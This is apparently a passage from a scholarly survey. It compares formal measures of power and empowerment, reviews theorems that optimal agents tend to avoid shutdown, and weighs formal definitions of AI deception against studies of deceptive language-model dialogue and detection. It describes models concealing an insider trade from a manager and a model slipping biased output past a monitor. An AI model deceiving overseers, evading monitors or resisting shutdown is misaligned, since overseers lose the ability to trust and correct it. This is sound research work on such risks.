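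A and B are unranked. If only one of A's two outcomes is worth anything, a person in A gets it for certain and a person in B gets it 70% of the time. If only one of the other two outcomes is worth anything, a person in A never gets it. Here the measures part: POWER is slightly higher for B, and empowerment is clearly higher for A. (Unranked pairs need not cause disagreement. A and the lottery are also unranked, yet A scores higher in every column.)

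In B, the expected reward of each action is 0.1 times the sum of all four rewards plus 0.6 times the reward of its own outcome. The sum averages 2 and the largest reward averages 0.8, so the best action is worth an average of 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, which is B's POWER. For empowerment, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome before the action is known, and 1.36 bits remain afterward. Having four targets helps the person in B find a good one, which raises POWER, but the frequent misses make it hard to tell from the outcome which action the person took.

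Ji and colleagues give a similar example. From one state an agent can reach either of two final states quite reliably, and from another it can aim at any of three but often lands in the wrong one. Empowerment is higher for the first state, but the average reward the agent can obtain is higher for the second if the rewards do not favour any state in advance.

The ranking of A and B also depends on the settings of a single measure. W is higher for B when ζ is below about 1.94 and higher for A above that. The ranking by POWER depends on which reward distribution is used, even if rewards are independent and identically distributed across outcomes. If each reward is either 1 or 0 and the chance of a 1 is 0.1, POWER is 0.19 for A and 0.25 for B. If the chance is 0.9, it is 0.99 for A and 0.96 for B. Reliability matters more relative to variety as good outcomes become more common.

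POWER and W come from different research traditions, but they rank positions in one-step problems identically for one distribution of goals. In this distribution, exactly one of N outcomes is worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and each outcome is equally likely to be the valuable one. POWER is then the average, over all outcomes, of the best chance of reaching that outcome. If the person always chooses the best action for their goal, W with ζ = 1 equals log(N × POWER), so the two measures give the same ordering.

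### A bound that does not fix the ranking

Heitzig and Potham proved that W is never lower than empowerment when one person makes a single choice, each possible outcome is a separate goal, ζ is 1, and the person always takes the action most likely to achieve the goal.

A theorem by Ji and colleagues helps explain why. The outcome probabilities that each action produces can be treated as a point in a space. Empowerment is the radius of this set of points, which is the distance from the best possible centre to the farthest point. Distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The theorem applies to a version of empowerment in which the agent can react to what happens and the future state is the one at a random stopping time. The theorem also shows that this version respects inclusion, since adding points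 to a set cannot reduce its radius.

The bound comes from a centre that gives each outcome a probability proportional to the best chance any action has of reaching it. In B, each best chance is 0.7, and they add up to 2.8. No action gives an outcome more than its best chance, so no point is farther from this centre than W = log₂ 2.8 = 1.49. The radius therefore cannot exceed W, and in B it is 0.64.

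For ζ above 1, Heitzig and Potham's bound applies to empowerment minus (ζ − 1) times the uncertainty remaining after the action, so ordinary empowerment can exceed W. For example, if each of two actions produces its own outcome 60% of the time and the other's 40% of the time, empowerment is 0.03 bits and W with ζ = 2 is −0.47. The bound can also fail when people make mistakes.

Heitzig and Potham restate the inequality in 2026, but their new measure multiplies the value of a goal by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With γ below 1, a choice between two certain outcomes one step away has slightly less than 1 bit of power and exactly 1 bit of empowerment. The new version of the inequality therefore strictly requires γ = 1. In 2025, they had only conjectured that similar inequalities hold for longer sequences of decisions.

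The two measures can rank positions differently even where the bound holds. Positions A and B satisfy it with ζ = 1, but W is higher for B and empowerment is higher for A.

### Options that people cannot use

Some measures reasonably do not respect inclusion, because adding options can make it harder to choose the right one. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who chooses from a menu of k options, each of which achieves a different goal. The person picks the right one with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β measures how reliably they choose. With β = 2 and the measure's parameter ζ = 2, a menu of 6 options gives 1.09 bits of power and a menu of 20 gives 0.65, while empowerment rises from 2.58 to 4.32 bits. The longer menu contains everything on the shorter one, but the person finds what they want only 28% of the time, compared with 60% on the shorter menu. Power is highest when the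 menu has (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, here about 6.

POWER has the same difficulty because it assumes optimal choices. Turner and colleagues note that some policy selects the winning lottery ticket, although nobody would say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. They suggest replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows.

In their example, half of the actions in one state lead to one outcome and half to another. In a second state, an astronomically large number of actions lead to the same outcome, and two other outcomes can each be reached by only one action. With uniform rewards, POWER is 2/3 in the first state and 3/4 in the second. For an agent that will never find the two rare actions, POWER in the second state falls to 1/2.

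Human power can also depend on what an AI system chooses to do. Oberman considers a person who follows an AI adviser in a fraction ε of their decisions, and defines the person's power, for each utility function, as the best value they can *guarantee* whatever the adviser says.

Suppose the person can have either of two outcomes, ε is 0.3, and the adviser always recommends what the person was going to do anyway. The person always gets the outcome they want, so Heitzig and Potham's measure is 1 bit. But the adviser could recommend the other outcome, so the guaranteed chance of each is only 0.7. Putting these chances into the same formula, with ζ = 2, gives −0.03 bits.

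Oberman compares this to the republican idea of freedom, under which a person is unfree if someone else could interfere at will, even if nobody does. The first figure is relevant to an overseer who trusts a prediction of the AI system's behaviour, and the second to an overseer who worries that the behaviour might change.

The inclusion order is useful here without changes because it compares the same person in the same state under different amounts of influence. Oberman proved that, for any utility function, more influence never increases the person's guarantee. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend any action the person could take, and that the person's own choices on the remaining occasions do not depend on the advice.

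### Having power and seeking it

A state can offer a lot of power without any agent trying to reach it. Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. To find out whether agents tend to choose such actions, they ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

They define "most" by taking any reward function and permuting its rewards among the states in every possible way. An action tends to be optimal if, for every starting reward function, it is optimal under at least as many permutations as the alternative. For example, suppose a patient agent can either enter a shutdown state forever or go on to one of two other final states, and the three states are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Avoiding shutdown is optimal in four of the six permutations, because in those four the best state is one of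 the other two.

One of the theorems applies to a fork where the futures open after action a contain a copy of those open after action a′, meaning the same futures with some of the states swapped. For every discount factor, a then tends to seek more POWER than a′ and also tends to be optimal. The POWER result requires that a′ never leads back to the fork, and the optimality result requires that no third action at the fork leads to the same states. A copy is easier to find than the identical futures that the inclusion order requires, but it supports a conclusion only about most permutations, not about every reward function.

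Another theorem covers agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited time. They tend to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run behaviours, if the larger contains a copy of the smaller and the two do not overlap with the remaining possibilities. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so avoiding it is optimal under most permutations of a reward function if there are several other places to stay. In Turner and colleagues' example, the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid an immediate death, even though few of them resemble the game's score. Optimal policies' tendency to keep options open also helps explain why Xu and Rivera's goal-directedness score tracks features connected with POWER.

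However, seeking POWER is not always optimal. In Turner and colleagues' counterexample, a patient agent can go north or north-east. The northern state gives access to every worthwhile long-run behaviour that the north-eastern state does, and more, so its POWER is higher (3/4 compared with 2/3). But with independent uniform rewards, going north is optimal with probability 1/3 and going north-east with probability 2/3.

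An example with three restaurants shows how this can happen. A side street leads straight to two of them, while a longer road leads to a junction that gives access to all three. The junction offers more choice, but the side street is quicker whenever the agent's favourite is one of the first two, so for most preferences going to the junction is a detour. Comparing the options by inclusion shows which position offers more, but not which one an agent with a particular goal should choose.

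Ji and colleagues draw a related distinction between having control and using it. A hiker on a mountain peak can take many trails down. A policy that maximises the control *available* climbs to the peak and stays there, while one that maximises the control *exercised* from the peak takes different trails down on different occasions. Both quantities are called empowerment, so a claim that an agent "maximises empowerment" can describe either behaviour.

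Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make such a claim about AIXI, the idealised agent that also appears in Kosoy's work on goal-directedness. They study a version that learns by predicting its own actions. Their "variational empowerment" equals ordinary empowerment minus a penalty for the gap between the predicted policy and the optimal one, and they argue that this gap shrinks to zero as the agent learns. If so, the two quantities become equal, but the agent need not seek states where either is high. For example, if the reward is highest in a room without exits where actions have no effect, an optimal agent goes there and stays. Its empowerment then falls to zero, even though the gap still shrinks to zero.

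### The assumed distribution of rewards

David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney object, according to Oberman, that the theorems about power-seeking get their generality from the assumed distribution of rewards. POWER does depend on that distribution. If the distribution puts all its weight on a reward for being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER.

Turner and colleagues have a partial answer, because their theorems hold for the permutations of any distribution, including one that consists of a single known reward function. But the theorems count every permutation equally, and developers are not equally likely to choose each one. In the example with six permutations, two favour shutdown. If developers pick one of those two 95% of the time, the system will probably shut down, so its behaviour cannot be predicted from the count of four to two.

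Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they say it may be hard to find a permutation that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. This is a plausible claim about engineering, but the theorems do not prove it. Turner and colleagues also caution that their results cover optimal policies in finite MDPs, while in many real tasks the agent cannot observe the full situation, and trained systems are rarely optimal.

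*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the argument to many non-optimal decision procedures, provided that changing their parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes. The share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. The simple fork shows the same pattern for optimal agents. With 99 alternatives to shutdown instead of two, 99% of the permutations of distinct rewards favour avoiding shutdown. Turner's extension answers the objection that real systems are not optimal, but it still relies on counting parameter settings, so the objection about how to weight them remains.

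Oberman responds by arguing from a single specified reward instead of a distribution. Oberman accepts that this rules out the claim that power-seeking is optimal for most goals, because "most" requires some way of counting them.

Replacing rewards with information does not avoid the problem either. Ji and colleagues proved that, with finitely many states, empowerment sets a minimum for the average reward an agent can obtain by choosing its best learned skill. The proof assumes random rewards that favour no state in advance. If the rewards vary mainly in ways the agent cannot control, high empowerment may bring almost no benefit.

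Continuous outcomes cause a similar problem. A person who can put a grain of sand in any of a million distinguishable positions has about 20 bits of empowerment, but hardly any goal depends on which position the grain is in. Heitzig and Potham's list of goals also acts as a set of weights. If B's third and fourth outcomes count as one goal, W with ζ = 2 falls from 0.97 to 0.70 bits for B and stays at 1 for A.

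These objections do not affect every claim about shutdown. A running system that can reliably switch itself off can reach the same long-run future as one that is already off, and usually others too. For a patient system, the inclusion order therefore ranks running at least as high as being off, whatever the distribution of rewards. This is enough to show that shutdown does not increase such a system's power. The claim that most systems would resist shutdown also requires a judgement about which goals they are likely to have.

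## Deception: whether intention and belief are required

Formal definitions of deception differ on whether the deceiver must intend to mislead. Intentional definitions require the deceiver to aim at misleading someone and not to share the false belief. A seller who hides a car's past accident meets both conditions, because the seller wants the buyer to believe something the seller knows is false. Functional definitions require only that a signal misleads its receiver in a way that serves the sender. They therefore include a stick insect that predators mistake for a twig, even though the insect has no intentions about what the predators believe.

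### Belief and intention in causal games

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues expressed the intentional view in causal games, which are causal influence diagrams with several decision-makers. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition, a sender S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

- S intentionally causes T's decision,
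- T believes φ, and φ is false, and
- S does not believe φ.

The definitions of belief and intention refer only to behaviour. An agent *believes* φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. An agent *intends* an outcome if it would be just as willing to follow some other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. The first condition for deception concerns T's decision, not T's belief, so it departs slightly from the usual idea that a deceiver intends to create a false belief.

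Their main example is a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. T cannot see which, but sees whether S defends or retreats and then decides whether to attack. T earns 1 for attacking a weak S or sparing a strong one. S earns 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. If T attacks when S retreats but not when S defends, a weak S earns 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so S always defends. T then never attacks, which is the right choice nine times out of ten.

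When S is weak, all three conditions hold:

- **Intention.** Always defending earns S an average of 2.9, and the honest policy of retreating when weak earns 2.8. If T were certain not to attack, the honest policy would earn 3 and S would switch to it. S therefore intends to keep T from attacking.
- **T's false belief.** T would attack if it had observed that S is weak, but not if it had observed that S is strong. Since T does not attack, it believes that S is strong.
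- **S's lack of belief.** S defends whatever its type, so its behaviour does not depend on whether it is strong. By this test S does not believe that it is strong. It does not believe that it is weak either, although it has observed that it is.

The third condition therefore excludes sincere senders but not indifferent ones.

Ward, with a partly different group, developed the account of intention further. According to Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, a policy π intentionally causes an outcome if there is an alternative policy π̂ such that

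E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_fixed].

Here U_fixed is the utility when certain variables, in certain situations, are held at the values they would have under π. These variables must include the outcome, and the inequality must fail for every smaller set of variables or situations, including the empty set. This excludes side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Guaranteeing the money would remove his reason to start the fire, but guaranteeing the car's destruction would not. In the war game, S intends to prevent an attack only when S is weak, because a strong S defends under the honest policy too.

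This definition uses the agent's own model of the world, which outsiders can rarely inspect. A second, behavioural version depends on whether the agent would change its policy if someone fixed the outcome. Ward and colleagues proved that the two versions are equivalent if the agent responds optimally to every change and keeps its policy over an alternative only when the policy is strictly better. They also compared their definition with an earlier one by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. If an agent intends to *influence* a variable in the earlier sense, it intentionally causes at least one of that variable's outcomes in the new sense. But the earlier definition of intending to *bring about* an outcome can give the opposite result. Suppose a video app earns most when its user falls asleep with a video running, but the app cannot influence whether the user falls asleep. The user's watching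 counts as intended only when the user is asleep under the earlier definition, and only when the app's choice of video made the difference under the new one.

The behavioural test is easy to misapply to language models. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call an ambulance. When the user added that one was already coming, it gave advice about aspirin instead, which suggests that it had intended to get the user an ambulance. But it also translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused to do so when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence drew its attention to the text's subject.

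### Signals that mislead

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines deception without requiring intention. A signal is deceptive if the receiver's response actually or potentially benefits the sender, the response is rational given what the receiver believes, and this belief conflicts with the sender's. The survey presents this definition as independent of mental states, but the last condition refers to the sender's belief. The definition also does not require the receiver's belief to be false. If a program wrongly believes that a car is faulty and persuades a buyer that it is sound, the signal can count as deceptive even though the buyer's belief is true.

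The survey draws on research into animal signals, where the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed an influential definition in 2010. On his account, a signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. A signal that misinforms is deceptive if senders use it systematically and gain at the receiver's expense.

Fallis and Lewis (2019), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, object that Skyrms's test counts too much as misinformation. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and someone lifts the third cup and finds it empty. The probability of each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so the test counts the person as misinformed, although they have only learned something true. Fallis and Lewis say that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate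 overall.

They also require that the sender's benefit explain why the sender uses the signal. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, compared with 0 if the receiver knew the truth. Skyrms would count this as a benefit, but an uninformative signal would have earned 12, so the misleading one may be a mistake. They drop the requirement that the receiver loses, because people tell white lies for the listener's sake.

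Even within this family, the verdict on a standard example has changed. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Once the males' responses have adapted to the mixture of signallers, the signal correctly indicates that one kind of female or the other is nearby. Fallis and Lewis therefore concluded, reluctantly, that it is not deceptive. They later reversed this verdict in *Animal deception and the content of signals* by giving a new account of what signals mean. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects to judging signals one at a time, because Skyrms's definition can label some signals deceptive even when they belong to a code that respects the differing interests of sender and receiver equally.

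The two families of definitions classify the war game differently. Every S defends, whether strong or weak, so seeing the defence leaves T's probability that S is strong at 0.9. Because the signal does not change T's probabilities, it is not misleading under the definitions of Skyrms or of Fallis and Lewis, but it is the standard example of deception under Ward's.

### Five test cases

The table applies three published definitions to the war game and five other cases. Except for Ward's verdict on the war game, these applications are new.

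| Case | Ward's definition | Chen and colleagues | Fallis and Lewis (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak S defends in the war game | Deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
| True but misleading statement | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Omission | Deceptive | Deceptive | Only if silence itself misleads |
| Poker program's bluff | Only if bluffing pays on average and the opponent folds | Deceptive if the opponent folds | Deceptive |
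| Honest mistake that pays | Not deceptive | Not deceptive, but unclear if training reinforces it | Only if something reinforces it |
| Role that the user knows is fiction | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |

Suppose the seller of a car with a failing engine truthfully says that it passed its last inspection. Sellers of sound cars can say this more often, so the statement makes the buyer more confident that the car is sound. All three definitions count this as deception. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) also points out that someone can deceive without saying anything false.

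In a case of omission, the buyer already assumes that the car is sound, and the seller says nothing. Ward's definition treats staying silent as a decision like any other, and the seller makes it to get the sale. The survey explicitly counts strategic silence as deception. For Fallis and Lewis, whether silence deceives depends on what other sellers do. If all sellers stay silent whatever the state of the car, the buyer learns nothing from silence, and the seller is only withholding information. If some sellers of faulty cars do admit the faults, silence suggests a sound car and can mislead. A logical system by Sakama and Caminada, which the 2016 review describes, avoids this problem by using separate symbols for bringing something about and letting it be the case.

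Suppose the pot holds 2 chips, a bet costs 1, and the program's hand is equally likely to be strong or weak. The program bets with every strong hand and bluffs with a third of its weak ones. A bet raises the probability that the hand is strong from 1/2 to 3/4, so a bluff misleads. In equilibrium, the opponent calls two-thirds of the time. A bluff then wins 2 chips a third of the time and loses 1 chip otherwise, so it averages 0, the same as giving up the hand.

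This creates a problem for the formal account of intention. Never bluffing earns the program just as much, even without a guaranteed fold. Compared with that alternative, the program does not intend the fold, so the account does not classify the textbook bluff as deceptive. If the opponent folds half the time, a bluff earns 0.5 on average, and the program does intend the fold. The calculation omits the usual reason for bluffing, which is that an opponent who noticed the program never bluffed would stop calling its strong hands. Fallis and Lewis avoid the problem because they accept that a signal's role in an equilibrium explains why it persists.

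Suppose a shop's program misreads the catalogue, tells a customer that a laptop has 32 gigabytes of memory when it has 16, and makes the sale. The program acts on the same mistake itself, for example when it orders compatible parts, so it shares the customer's belief. That rules out deception under Ward's definition and the survey's. On Fallis and Lewis's account, the error is an accident.

If training rewards sales and so reinforces the error, Fallis and Lewis can count it as deceptive. The survey is ambiguous about this case. It separates deception from *hallucination*, in which a model generates false or unsupported content, by three signs: the signal becomes more likely as its benefit grows, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver believes and does. The reinforced error can show all three, but it doesn't meet the survey's formal definition as long as the program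 believes what it says.

Suppose a user asks a model to play a guard who assures the president that no secrets have leaked. If the user knows that this is fiction, nobody acquires a false belief. None of the definitions then applies, even if the model takes the scene to be real, because they cover only successful deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines deception as a deliberate *attempt*, so on its definition it matters whether the model takes the scene to be real.

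### Comparing measures with human judgement

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared five measures of deception directly. Language models played both sides of conversations in which a seller promoted a house, a nutritionist gave advice, a charity worker asked for a donation, or two parties divided a set of items. The study used separate model queries to judge the speaker's statements and estimate the listener's beliefs. Twenty people then rated 60 dialogues in total, 15 for each task, on a scale from 1 to 5 for how deceptive they were.

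| Measure | What it scores | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener's beliefs end up | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | How much the listener's beliefs change, in either direction | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Share of statements that a model judges deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of statements that a model judges false | 0.609 |
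| Deception rating | A model's average rating of the statements from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

Belief misalignment, which Abdulhai and colleagues proposed, had the highest correlation, but its lead over deceptive regret is small. They report no margins of error for these correlations. If each dialogue counts as one independent observation, rough 95% intervals are 0.67 to 0.87 for belief misalignment and 0.60 to 0.84 for deceptive regret.

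The two leading measures also disagree about honest speakers. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a house has a garage. The house has none, and an honest seller says so, which lowers the buyer's estimate to 10%. Deceptive regret is 0.4, the same as if a lie had raised the estimate to 90%. Belief misalignment is −0.4 for the honest seller and +0.4 for the liar. Both measures can still correlate well with human ratings if few of the sampled conversations contain true statements that surprise the listener.

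The study also does not show that people ignore intention when they judge deception. The speakers' instructions gave them the true facts, so false statements were rarely honest mistakes, and the sample could hardly separate the two families of definitions. Under belief misalignment, an honest mistake would score as deceptive, and an omission that left the listener's false belief unchanged would score 0.

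### Finding out what a model believes

Applying an intentional definition requires evidence about what a model believes and wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have enough clear examples of *strategic* deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Without such examples, they cannot test whether a detector works.

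A simple habit can be mistaken for a strategy. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden. It may have a theory about its owner's beliefs, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Continuing to whine at a clearly sceptical owner suggests a habit. Similarly, one model learned through training to describe loan applicants of certain nationalities more critically, which got its bias past a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality. It could have learned to do this without representing the monitor's beliefs.

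Another difficulty is that prompts can change what a model believes. Researchers often ask a model a question in a neutral setting, then treat a contradictory answer elsewhere as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. It kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, which they interpret as a real change of belief. When they instead used prompts from MASK, an honesty test that includes the scene with the guard and the president, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly once told to stop role-playing. Two false statements may therefore need different explanations even though both contradict what the model says elsewhere.

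This difficulty remains under the behavioural definition of belief, which depends on what the model would have done if it had observed that φ was false. A prompt that provides this observation may also change how the model interprets its task. Written reasoning can help when it includes a plan to mislead, although Smith and colleagues warn that future models may deceive without writing the plan down.

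Wu and colleagues tried to measure models' beliefs by also asking them an easier question. The models had to work out whether one person could contact another through a chain of acquaintances. A "deceptive behaviour" score counted cases where a model answered a long problem wrongly but a related shorter one correctly. A "deceptive intention" score measured whether the model did better when the chain was complete than when a link was missing. Both scores rose with difficulty for most of the 16 models. Wu and colleagues treat high values on both as strong evidence of deception, and say that neither score is enough by itself. But a model that tends to overlook missing links in long chains would also score high on both, without knowing that its answers are wrong.

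### Deceptive outputs and deceptive mechanisms

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes a related criticism of much of this research. A program could toss one coin to decide whether to announce an insider trade and another to decide whether to say it will admit the trade. A quarter of the time, it would announce that it will make the trade and conceal it. This output looks deceptive, but the program did not choose concealment for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov distinguishes four mistaken inferences and tests each on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

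- **From a later report to an earlier commitment.** The models had to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later, they gave answers spread across all ten. Every run had the same text up to that point, so no run could have contained its own hidden choice. When the prompt specified the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability.
- **From an output to a preference.** Models usually pick each word partly at random. A model can therefore give a false answer even though it assigned the true one a higher probability.
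- **From a preference for a falsehood to a preference for misleading.** A model may favour a false answer because it is wrong, or for some other reason unrelated to the listener.
- **From a misleading strategy to one that the model originated.** The strategy may come from the prompt or the training data.

The test of the third inference comes closest to the intentional definitions. The models played a trader who had used inside information and had to report to a manager. Gemma's preference for denying the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This is evidence that the manager's knowledge affected the answer, but the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. With positively framed questions it was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, and with negatively framed ones it was 8 points and 1 point.

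For the fourth inference, Shkolnikov compared models given only a goal and a motive for concealment with models also told how to mislead the manager. The added instructions raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The models therefore did not fully supply the strategy themselves, though this does not show that they cannot devise one. Where a strategy comes from matters for whether the model is an agent with aims of its own, but not for whether it meets Ward's definition. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit also allows the objective to come from outside the model.

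### Whether the two families compete

The families of definitions often serve different purposes. Protecting customers from bad purchases requires knowing whether the customers end up with false beliefs, whatever the cause. Predicting how a system will behave under a new supervisor requires knowing why it misled the old one. A model that conceals information only from people who lack it may adapt to the new supervisor, while a model that conceals it out of fixed habit may not.

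The definitions compete when a rule has to use one of them. Several lists of requirements for corrigibility forbid a system from deceiving its overseers. If deception means belief misalignment, a system can break this rule by making an honest mistake. Under Ward's definition, a system can acquire a false belief in training, keep it because it benefits the system, and pass it on to its overseers without breaking the rule.

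Functional and intentional definitions of deception may differ less than they appear to. Functional definitions exclude accidents by requiring that something, such as evolution or training, reinforces the misleading signal. Under the behavioural test of intention, a system intends an outcome if it would change its policy were that outcome certain anyway. A finished program may not change its policy, but its training process might stop favouring the signal. If the system includes its training process, as Kenton and colleagues allow when they identify agents, a reinforced signal could meet the intentional condition too. Nobody appears to have proved a general result of this kind. Such a result would also leave the war game unresolved, because the disagreement there is over whether a signal can deceive without changing the receiver's probabilities.

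## When agreement between researchers counts as evidence

If someone proved that functional and intentional definitions of deception coincide once the system includes its training process, the result would hold no matter who wrote the definitions. The same is true of Carey and Everitt's theorem about non-obstruction, even though they chose the exact wording of both sides. Other readers may still find mistakes in the proofs.

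It matters who wrote the definitions when someone concludes that they agree because they all capture the right or natural notion. This inference treats researchers as witnesses. Two witnesses who give the same description of a stranger are convincing if they stood in different places, but much less convincing if one told the other what to say.

There may also be no single right notion to find. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) describes biologists' search for a measure B of how wide a range of habitats a species uses. A species that uses N habitats equally should score N, for instance, and merging two equally broad populations that do not overlap should add their scores. Two formulas meet these requirements. If p is the share of the species found in each habitat, one sets log B = −Σ p log p and the other sets 1/B = Σ p². For fruit flies in Puerto Rico,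 the first gives *Drosophila melanogaster* a higher score than a species labelled X6 (14.4 against 13.9), while the second gives it a lower score (10.5 against 12.0). Levins says neither is the "true" measure. He recommends reporting both, and expects the choice to depend partly on which one leads to better predictions.

### Robust results

Philosophers of science call a result *robust* if several different methods or models lead to it. Levins proposed the idea for population biology, where every model is simplified and a result may come from the simplifications. He suggested studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways but share a biological assumption. If the models lead to similar results, he argued, those results probably don't depend on the simplifications in any one model.

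One of his robust results is that species in unpredictable environments evolve to tolerate a broader range of conditions. It follows from three models, one with two distinct environments, one with a continuous range of environments, and one with a simple genetic mechanism that the other two lack. He contrasts this with the claim that a higher natural growth rate leads to a smaller average population. Two standard models imply that claim, but both have the peculiarity that a high growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster. Adding a term for outside predators to the simpler model can reverse the result. Agreement between those two models was therefore poor evidence about real populations.

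Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that models that must share an assumption cannot be independent. They also argued that if at least one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true, but if all of them are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement guarantees nothing. Biologists usually know that all their models are false in some respect.

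Levins (1993) replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that the shared assumption is the point of the method. Let C be the core that all the models share, and let V₁, V₂ and so on be the parts that vary. Suppose C together with any one of the V's implies the result R. If the V's cover every admissible alternative, C implies R by itself. If they cover only a wide range of alternatives, one can be fairly confident that C usually leads to R. Observation is still needed to determine whether C is true.

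Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, develops this reply with models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, the ratio of average predator numbers to average prey numbers is rb/m, where r is the prey's growth rate, m is the predators' death rate, and b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that harms both species lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls and prey become relatively more common. This still happens if modellers limit the size of the prey population, and if they also limit how much each predator can eat. The simplest model's endless regular cycles disappear once the prey population is limited. Weisberg concludes that a robust theorem is conditional. If two species regulate each other in this way, then a general pesticide favours the prey, other things being equal. Researchers still have to check that the species in a particular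 lake do.

The same reasoning applies to definitions, such as those based on the idea that a goal should predict a system's behaviour better than some rival description does. If every reasonable choice of rival description, prior and error model gave the same verdict on a system, the verdict would follow from that idea alone. That would be useful to know, but it would not show that the idea is the right account of goal-directedness. For the falling stone, the verdict does depend on these choices.

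### The price of a common source

*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) explains the appeal of independent methods with a formula. If m methods each fail independently with probability p, they all fail together with probability pᵐ. For example, three such methods that each fail one time in ten all fail together one time in a thousand. Wimsatt also warns that methods may look independent when they are not, and that this can be hard to detect.

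Suppose researchers apply three definitions to a hard case. Each definition has a 0.9 probability of giving the verdict that fits a single underlying notion if such a notion exists, and a 0.3 probability if it doesn't.

If the definitions are independent, all three give the verdict with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 if there is one notion and 0.3³ = 0.027 if there is not. Agreement then multiplies the odds in favour of a single notion by 0.729/0.027 = 27. If all three take their verdict from a common source, they amount to one opinion, and the factor is only 0.9/0.3 = 3. With an even chance of a common source, it is

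(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.729) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.027) = 0.8145/0.1635 ≈ 5.

| Chance of a common source | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a single notion, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 13.7 | 0.93 |
| 25% | 8.1 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 3 | 0.75 |

A 10% chance that the definitions share a source is enough to halve the factor, because three definitions with no single notion behind them would rarely agree by luck. In the 50% row, if there is no single notion, a shared source accounts for 92% of the cases in which the definitions agree.

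Collecting more definitions hardly helps when they may share a source. With an even chance of a common source, agreement multiplies the odds of a single notion by at most 5.05, with four definitions, and by only 4.2 with ten. Agreement among ten independent definitions would multiply the odds by about 59,000. The factor falls after four because ten independent definitions would all agree only 35% of the time even if there were a single notion, so perfect agreement among that many starts to suggest copying.

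These probabilities are invented, and real definitions usually share some but not all of their sources. Wimsatt gives a real example of the problem. Biologists had long argued about *group selection*, in which natural selection acts between groups as well as between individuals. Twelve mathematical models all implied that it would rarely matter. Michael Wade then found in experiments with flour beetles that group selection could overpower individual selection working in the opposite direction.

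Wade examined the models and found five common assumptions, all false and all unfavourable to group selection. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups, although differences in reproduction have a much larger effect. The modellers included both supporters and sceptics of group selection, so neither a shared opinion nor a wish for this result explains the pattern. Wimsatt blames a shared habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals.

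### Ruling out other explanations

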